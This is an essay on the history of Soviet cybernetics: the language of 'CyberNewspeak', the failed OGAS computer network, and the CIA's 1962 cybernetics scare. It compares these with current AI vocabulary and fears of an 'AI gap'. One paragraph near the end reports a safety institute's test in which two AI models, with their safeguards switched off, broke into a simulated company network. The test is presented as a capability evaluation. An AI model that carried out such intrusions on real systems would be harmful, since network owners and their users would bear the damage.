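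Berg's writing from this time combined the two languages. In 1962 he promised that cybernetic machines would solve the problem of "continuous optimal planning and control", and dismissed anyone who found this strange as a conservative unwilling to understand elementary truths. He made the promise in cyberspeak, but judged his opponents' character in the manner of newspeak. Philosophers adapted dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, to make room for cybernetics.

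The vocabulary was easy for officials to adopt. Peters observes that the Soviet state already described itself as a "socialist democracy" in which leaders and masses responded to each other, which sounded like feedback, and that "noise reduction" could be a polite name for censorship. The Russian language also helped, because *upravlenie* can mean controlling a machine, managing a factory or governing a country, so a speaker could move from one to another without noticing a metaphor.

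The vocabulary also spread because using it helped people's careers. The Council began with eight sections, and by 1967 it also covered chemistry, psychology, transport and justice. There was also a "geographical" and an "agricultural" cybernetics. A laboratory head could gain official approval for a project by adding an adjective to its name and changing nothing else. These titles fit Gerovitch's description of the late 1960s as a time of shallow fashion, but we can't tell from them how many people wanted promotion and how many wanted protection, because a persecuted geneticist and an opportunist would have used the same label.

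The result was CyberNewspeak, which let officials describe decisions they had already made as optimal control. Critics had fewer ways to challenge officials, because reformers had offered this same language as the alternative to official speech.

### Whether the language or the patrons did the work

This history suggests that a language that claims to be neutral may be easy to take over. The feedback equation works with any target, so whoever has power can choose it. Reformers had an efficient economy in mind as the target, but officials could substitute the existing plan.

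Peters gives more weight to institutions. The Council was two years old when the Party adopted its programme, and cybernetics then grew by absorbing other fields. In the later 1960s the Academy treated cybernetics as one of its four main divisions. Peters thinks that cybernetics drifted towards the mainstream because it already included most of it, and that its institutions had grown beyond what its ideas could support.

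Two comparisons favour Peters. Newspeak was not presented as neutral, yet by Gerovitch's account skilled speakers could bend it to their purposes. American scientists used much the same cybernetic vocabulary, but no political party made it part of its doctrine. Neutral language was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for capture.

But patronage does not explain why so many sciences sought protection under cybernetics. Nuclear physicists had richer patrons, but linguists could not have presented the study of grammar as nuclear physics. The vocabulary of cybernetics made a very broad alliance possible, and the Academy and the Party then decided who benefited from it. This conclusion is more modest than the one about neutral languages and fits the evidence better.

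### Local habits as universal thought

Gerovitch makes a related argument about AI in "Artificial Intelligence with a National Face" (2011). American and Soviet researchers both looked for universal, timeless mechanisms of thinking, but they took their examples from the ways of organizing and making decisions familiar in their own societies. In his view, their models therefore reveal more about those societies than about thought in general.

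Soviet researchers disputed American models. In 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the Logic Theory Machine, a program that searched for proofs in logic. The Soviet psychologist Veniamin Pushkin concluded that the program missed the real mechanisms of human creative thinking, as the historian Ekaterina Babintseva describes in *Rules of creative thinking*. But he based this conclusion on experiments with people, and an American psychologist could have drawn it from the same results.

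Dmitry Pospelov, a leader of Soviet AI, fits Gerovitch's account better. Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* places the research of the 1970s and 1980s within a larger movement to make Soviet government more rational. In a conference abstract, Kirtchik (2025) adds that AI specialists offered managers a new language and set of tools. Pospelov, according to the abstract, worked on the blurred border between controlling machines and managing societies. The idea was that an intelligent machine would take control where a system was too complex for people to manage.

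Simon had also studied administration before he turned to computers, so both countries' models drew partly on offices and managers. This supports Gerovitch's point about where the examples came from but weakens the contrast between the two nations. A model's origin also doesn't limit its use, since a proof found by an American program is just as valid in Moscow.

### Licklider and the unnoticed metaphor

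Gerovitch also claims that metaphors are most powerful when people stop noticing them. His main example is J. C. R. Licklider, an MIT psychologist who attended Wiener's weekly discussions and sat in on his lectures. Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) imagined a network of "thinking centers" where people and computers would work together. Symbiosis is a biological term for two species living closely together, and the article brought the cybernetic view of people and machines into computer science without using the word "cybernetics".

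Licklider then ran the computing office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The groups he funded built computers that many people could use at once, but their systems were incompatible. In 1963 he urged the groups to agree on standards so that the machines could exchange data. Robert Taylor, who headed the office later in the decade, began to connect the machines through the ARPANET, from which the Internet developed. In 1968 the two men published an article on the computer as a communication device. Gerovitch compares American scientists to the Molière character who doesn't know he has been speaking prose all his life.

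Licklider's own recollections support the connection with Wiener, but they do not show that a metaphor led to the network. Researchers with expensive, incompatible machines had a practical reason to share them, and Gerovitch himself says that the ARPANET's first aims were modest and that this may be why it succeeded. An unnoticed influence is also hard to test, because its absence from the documents counts as evidence for it. It is safer to claim that cybernetics helped Licklider see the computer as a means of communication when most of his colleagues still saw it as a calculator.

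### The vocabulary of AI

Peters treats Soviet cybernetics as a glimpse of an alternative information society, and the idea can be extended to the history of AI. The 1955 article put computing, communication and the study of the nervous system under a single name, and the Russian word for cybernetics is still almost a synonym for computing. In the same year, John McCarthy and three American colleagues, including Shannon, chose the name "artificial intelligence" instead when they sought funding for a summer project. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that they needed a label to tie together unrelated problems, appeal to the funder and distance them from Wiener's circle. The Soviet alternative did not last, and by the 1970s Soviet researchers were also calling their field artificial intelligence.

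Sue Curry Jansen's *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* similarly reads the field's early manifestos as texts for funders and administrators. Bender goes further, arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The term covers protein folding, face matching, chess and chatbots, and she thinks that success in one makes the others seem more credible. She also notes that people compared the brain to hydraulic machinery, the piano and telephone wiring before they compared it to the computer. Following the writer Ali Alkhatib, she calls AI an ideology that shifts authority from individuals towards central power. This is close to what Gerovitch says of CyberNewspeak, but the two cases are not the same. Her examples include American systems for screening families and for advertising. The companies behind such products compete with one another, as Soviet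 ministries did, but they have no single Party programme to quote.

Her point about the umbrella term is strongest for specialised programs but weaker for large language models, since one model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

Šekrst and Skansi trace "machine learning" and "neural network" to cyberspeak and argue that anyone who uses the terms accepts that machines really learn. This seems too strong. Engineers talk about a computer's memory without supposing that it remembers as a person does, and Soviet designers who wrote "storage" instead in the early 1950s built the same machines.

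A more direct reply to these critics is that today's vocabulary usually comes with measurements. When developers say that a model can reason, they publish test results, and outsiders can run many of the tests themselves. No national planning system existed to test when the 1961 volume appeared. Bender answers that a score on a limited set of questions does not establish a general ability, and that the testers may be reading "reasoning" into the prediction of likely words. That objection is fair for many question-and-answer tests, but it has less force when a model writes a proof that a checking program accepts, because the proof is correct however the model produced it. An accepted proof doesn't establish whether "reasoning" is the right word for the process, though, and people who rely on the word may expect abilities that nobody has tested.

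Some researchers still want a universal language. In *Cyberlanguage*, Ning and Ding (2026) propose one for people, AI systems, robots and digital models of physical objects. Each message would have physical, social, mental and computational parts. In their example, an order to a swarm of drones specifies a sector and altitude, a level of authorisation, an intention with a confidence of 0.92, and an algorithm. They cite Gerovitch's book only as one of five works supporting a general remark that new means of communication reshape society.

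Ning and Ding's scheme has the same difficulty as the example of the gene and the plan. It connects physical facts to social meanings by encoding both as data and then decoding it, which works only if each social meaning has its own code. If a command and a request both appear as "authorisation α", the receiver cannot tell which was sent. Ning and Ding acknowledge that whoever designs these codes will hold power over what people can express, and they call for democratic oversight. They also propose experiments, including one to test whether structured messages reduce errors from misunderstanding by at least 20 per cent. A good result would show that the drones and their operators understood the order, but not that the person who gave it had the authority to give it.

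## What computing promised the Soviet state and what Washington feared

The cyberneticians who described the Soviet economy as a feedback system also proposed a national computer network that would collect figures from every enterprise and use them to calculate better plans. The army engineer Kitov made one of the first proposals. Gerovitch, in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, describes it as a chain of underground centres for processing military information. Economists could use the centres' spare capacity in peacetime, but the military did not want civilian work on its machines.

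Economists tried again in the mid-1960s, when the Ministry of Defence was building its own network. According to Gerovitch's Baltic Worlds essay, the ministry replied that it got as much money as it asked for, that the economists got nothing, and that neither would get any if they cooperated.

Viktor Glushkov, who led the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, campaigned the longest. Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, follows his fight for a system called OGAS from 1963 until his death in 1982. OGAS was meant to manage the economy's flows of information in real time, over a network running from Moscow to tens of thousands of factory computer centres. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), written by an outside contractor, reports a later Soviet estimate that this would take 200 regional centres, 2,500 centres under the ministries and 22,000 others.

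The idea had official support, at least formally. In a 1963 resolution, the Party and the government started computerizing management, and planning began for a state network of computer centres. The Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan, the state planning agency, then fought over who would run the network. The designers finished their first analysis in 1966 and found that the necessary hardware did not exist.

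Gerovitch puts more weight on power. A network that sent factory data straight to the planners would have bypassed the officials who controlled that data. Those officials slowed the reform with reviews, revisions and reorganizations until it stopped. Gerovitch (2008), in *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, calls the outcome "InterNyet", after the Russian word for "no". He adds that computer specialists and economists also criticized and reshaped the plans. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, credits the success of the ARPANET to well-managed state subsidies and collaboration, which would mean the American network had the coordination that the planned economy lacked.

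### What the ministries built

Each ministry then built its own information system, incompatible with the others. In his Nautilus article, Gerovitch compares the ministries to fiefdoms because they would not share information or decision-making power. Even so, the state's budget for management and control systems grew from 1 billion rubles in 1966–70 to a projected 11 billion in 1981–85.

By the end of 1985 the Soviet Union had 3,672 computer systems for managing enterprises. According to the CIA study, only 8.4 per cent of the country's 44,000 or so industrial enterprises had one, although about a third of those with more than 500 employees did. Most of the systems were used for bookkeeping.

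A television factory in Lvov had one of the best computer systems for monitoring production. The system tracked work closely enough to time deliveries of parts to the minute, but the supply agencies planned deliveries only to within three or four months. The factory lost almost as much working time as before.

Forecasting supplies was no easier. A factory had to request its metal 125 days before the start of the year, but it usually received its orders only about a month before. The computer could calculate exactly how much metal each product needed, but someone still had to guess what the factory would make. Managers also liked to ask for more than they needed in case deliveries fell short, and a database made this harder because they had to falsify it consistently. Honest figures did not necessarily help them. A radio factory in Barnaul sent its ministry accurate computer reports, but the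 ministry kept cutting its requests.

Gerovitch writes that the number of documents circulating through the Soviet economy each year grew from about 4 billion in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

### How much the computers explain

Gerovitch concludes that computers "amplified the virtues and deficits" of the system that used them. In a bureaucracy that relied on distorted reports, computers produced more of these reports and delivered them faster.

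The document figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Three thousand documents per person per year is about eight a day, and Gerovitch's article gives no source for either total. The two counts may also define a document differently. Computers seem unlikely to have caused a 200-fold increase when more than nine in ten industrial enterprises had no management system. Ministries with computers may have demanded more reports from factories without them, but nobody has shown how much of the growth came from that.

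The CIA study supports a more modest conclusion. It found that computers mostly automated existing practices and left management as it was. In Lvov the supply system made the computer nearly useless, but was not itself made worse by it. The study gives Gerovitch some support in its findings on systems that controlled industrial processes, such as those in a chemical plant. In the early 1980s engineers installed about 520 of these a year, against 180 for managing enterprises. A likely reason is that process-control systems took their data from instruments, while management systems relied on people who could earn bonuses by reporting better figures.

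Poor equipment was another cause. The most common mainframes broke down about once a week, and terminals were scarce. But the economic system mattered more than the hardware, according to the study, and by the mid-1980s equipment was no longer users' main complaint.

Computerization was not a major cause of Soviet decline. Growth had been slowing since the 1960s, before most of the systems existed. The armed forces took a large share of Soviet resources, and in 1986 the price of oil, the country's main export, fell by about half. The whole computing programme from 1966 to 1985 was expected to cost 24.5 billion rubles, less than a twentieth of official national income for 1985 alone. Computers could have helped a good deal if factories had been free to act on the results, so their failure to help is better evidence of how tightly the economy constrained factories than of why it collapsed.

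### The cybernetics scare

American officials knew little of this in the early 1960s, but they had read the promises, and some officials were frightened. In August 1961 the CIA's senior research staff reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole". The agency set up a special branch under the analyst John J. Ford to study the danger.

On 15 October 1962 Ford gave an informal talk at the home of Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, with Attorney General Robert Kennedy in the audience. Ford was warning them about the Soviet commitment to cybernetics when news arrived that the Soviets had put missiles in Cuba. Two days later he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, the historian and special assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position.

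Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy on 20 October that by 1970 the USSR might have "a radically new production technology", in which self-teaching computers controlled whole complexes of industries through feedback. He concluded that if America went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished".

Kenneth Arrow, a mathematical economist who later won a Nobel prize, was unimpressed by Soviet mathematical planning. On 1 November he wrote to Walter Heller, the president's chief economic adviser, that it amounted to no more than the operations research American corporations were already doing. He said the Soviets had collected an enormous amount of data that nobody had worked out how to use. He thought better intelligence would do more for economic policy than computers, which might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

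In late November the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' work. Wiesner had run the electrical engineering department at MIT and regarded Wiener as his mentor. He put Arrow on a panel with a physiologist, a psychologist, several computer scientists and others. The panel met several times in 1963 and ended when Kennedy was killed and Wiesner resigned. Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer, also took part, and recalled in his memoirs that the panel had dismissed the CIA's thick report as "a fairy story".

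Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap ridiculous, though he paid for more research by George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré who had warned him of a coming "computer-gap". In 1964 he went to the Soviet Union to look for the results of what he called the "cybernetics binge", and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

### Plans mistaken for machines

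The CIA went on raising the alarm after the panel had dissolved.

| American forecast or report | What existed |
|---|---|
| 1962: whole complexes of industries under self-teaching computers by 1970 | About 400 management and control systems in the entire economy by 1970 |
| 1964: engineers drawing up plans for a national centre on a chosen site in Moscow | A planning institute in a few rooms, with no computer |
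| 1965: regional centres connected to one another by 1967 | Centres that rarely had more than one machine and no links to any network |
| 1966: 350 computer centres that "might become nodes" of a government network | No national network; the planning institute got its first computer in 1967 |

The count of 350 comes from the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966). The institute in the table is the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which the Soviet authorities created in 1963 to design the computerized planning system. Its first computer was a slow and unreliable Ural-14B. The institute had no building of its own, so it put the computer in a local high school. It later built a two-computer network by connecting the Ural to a better machine at its Leningrad branch.

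Gerovitch thinks the CIA's analysts confused the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians with government policy. This fits the 1961 report better than the later ones, because from 1963 the government did have a policy of computerizing management and was studying a network. The analysts' greater error was to assume that the state could carry out a plan once it had adopted it.

The analysts' sources made this error likely. The CIA's 1964 survey of Soviet AI research relied chiefly on openly published Soviet literature. Scientists wrote much of that literature to win support, so it was full of proposals, while the most capable Soviet computers were used for secret military work. The survey's own claim was more cautious than the alarms about planning: if AI succeeded in improving decisions, it would strengthen a "relatively monolithic system" like the Soviet one.

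### Did the scare pay for American AI?

Simon joked that the panel had been too honest. He wrote that if it had called the Soviet project dangerous, American AI would have had all the money it could use for years.

From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid lavishly for American AI anyway, including Project MAC at MIT. "It was heaven", Marvin Minsky of MIT recalled, because he could fund two projects and never had to choose between them. Gerovitch points out that this funding came around the time of the scare and that the people behind the two had ties to each other. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, was a friend of Wiesner's, had worked with two members of the panel, and divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's office.

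That shows a connection between the people, but not that fear of Soviet cybernetics led to the funding. Licklider had taken over the ARPA office at the start of October 1962, about two weeks before Ford's talk. By his own account, he persuaded Pentagon officials by arguing that commanders needed computers that answered them directly, and that the usual practice of submitting jobs in batches was "ridiculous" for that purpose. The scare may also have hurt cybernetics itself. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster remembered American funders neglecting the field, which by then had a communist flavour. To settle the question, historians would need an ARPA budget request or memorandum that used the Soviet threat to justify spending on AI, and Gerovitch does not cite one.

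### China and the hope of better planning

In *Stephen Kotkin on Stalin, Power, and the Art of Biography* (2024), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded that November, the historian and Stalin biographer Stephen Kotkin compared Soviet cybernetics with China's present hopes for technology. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him why the Soviets had been so obsessed with cybernetics and AI in the 1960s, and whether it was just a big mistake.

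Kotkin answered that the planned economy had never really existed. In practice the centre controlled some scarce goods and sent them to favoured factories, most of them military. Cybernetics offered a way to make planning work without giving up central control. He called this a fantasy, "the same one that the Chinese Communist Party has today", because the Party turns to technology to avoid reforming its institutions.

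He was describing what the Party wants from technology, and he gave no Chinese examples and made no forecast about Chinese AI. China also differs from the Soviet Union. Most Chinese firms buy and sell at market prices, so the country does not need a computer to tell a factory how much metal to order. Chinese companies also make competitive AI. The best downloadable models in late 2026 are Chinese, though they are some months behind the strongest American models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that when Amazon released its downloadable model Ergo that December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of it on two coding tests.

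But China can build excellent AI and still have officials who send false reports to Beijing, so good models do not disprove Kotkin's claim. Testing it would require looking at places where the Party has used AI instead of reform, for example by checking whether productivity rose afterwards at state-owned firms.

### AI as an instrument of government

Kirtchik finds that Soviet AI researchers cared more about coordinating large organizations than about imitating an individual mind. In the 1980s Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general, led a project called Granite to join the separate management systems into a single network that would use written descriptions as well as numbers. His namesake Dmitry Pospelov was drawn to the opposite idea, that many simple units can coordinate through local contact with no one in charge. He co-wrote a 1984 book on it called *The Orchestra Plays without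 a Conductor*. Neither approach had much effect on how the country was run. Germogen Pospelov estimated that the whole field had about 250 researchers in 1986.

Kirtchik connected this history to the present in a 2026 interview with the Japanese publication Worksight. She worries that people who believe a machine is objective will gradually leave decisions to it, even those the law reserves for a judge or a doctor, and that nobody will then be clearly responsible for mistakes. She thinks Soviet critics of thinking machines are useful again because they kept asking who has the right to decide.

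The Soviet record contains little of the deference she fears, though her question is a good one. The ministry that dealt with the Barnaul factory overruled the computer even when it was right. People are more likely to defer to a machine that usually performs well, and few Soviet management systems did. Downloadable models also change who can use AI to govern. The Soviet state decided which organizations got a computer, but a city council or an opposition party with adequate hardware can now run its own copy of a leading Chinese model.

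### The "AI gap"

Some technology commentators compare talk of an "AI gap" between the United States and China with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that it was behind. The commentators suspect that claims of a frightening gap help people who want larger budgets, whether or not the gap exists.

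The cybernetics scare is closer in subject, but it only partly supports this suspicion. Ford and Schlesinger exaggerated, but the White House then asked experts to check their claims. The experts said there was little to fear, and no crash programme followed.

Claims about Chinese AI models are easier to check than claims about Soviet planning were, because an engineer can download a Chinese model and test it, while Arrow had to rely on what people wrote. The test shows only the least the company can do, since it may keep a stronger model to itself, and it doesn't show what the Chinese government can do with AI. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is the kind of evidence that misled the CIA, because it records an intention.

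Evaluators also measure some dangerous abilities directly. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company's network. Still, the institute saw the models do this, while no American analyst ever saw a Soviet computer run an industry. Both models are American, so the test is no evidence of a Chinese lead, but it does show that an ability can be dangerous even if politicians are wrong about who is ahead.

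The false alarm of 1962 is a reason to ask what evidence a warning rests on, but it doesn't make later warnings false. American intelligence had also underestimated Soviet technology. In July 1949 it estimated that the first Soviet atomic bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.
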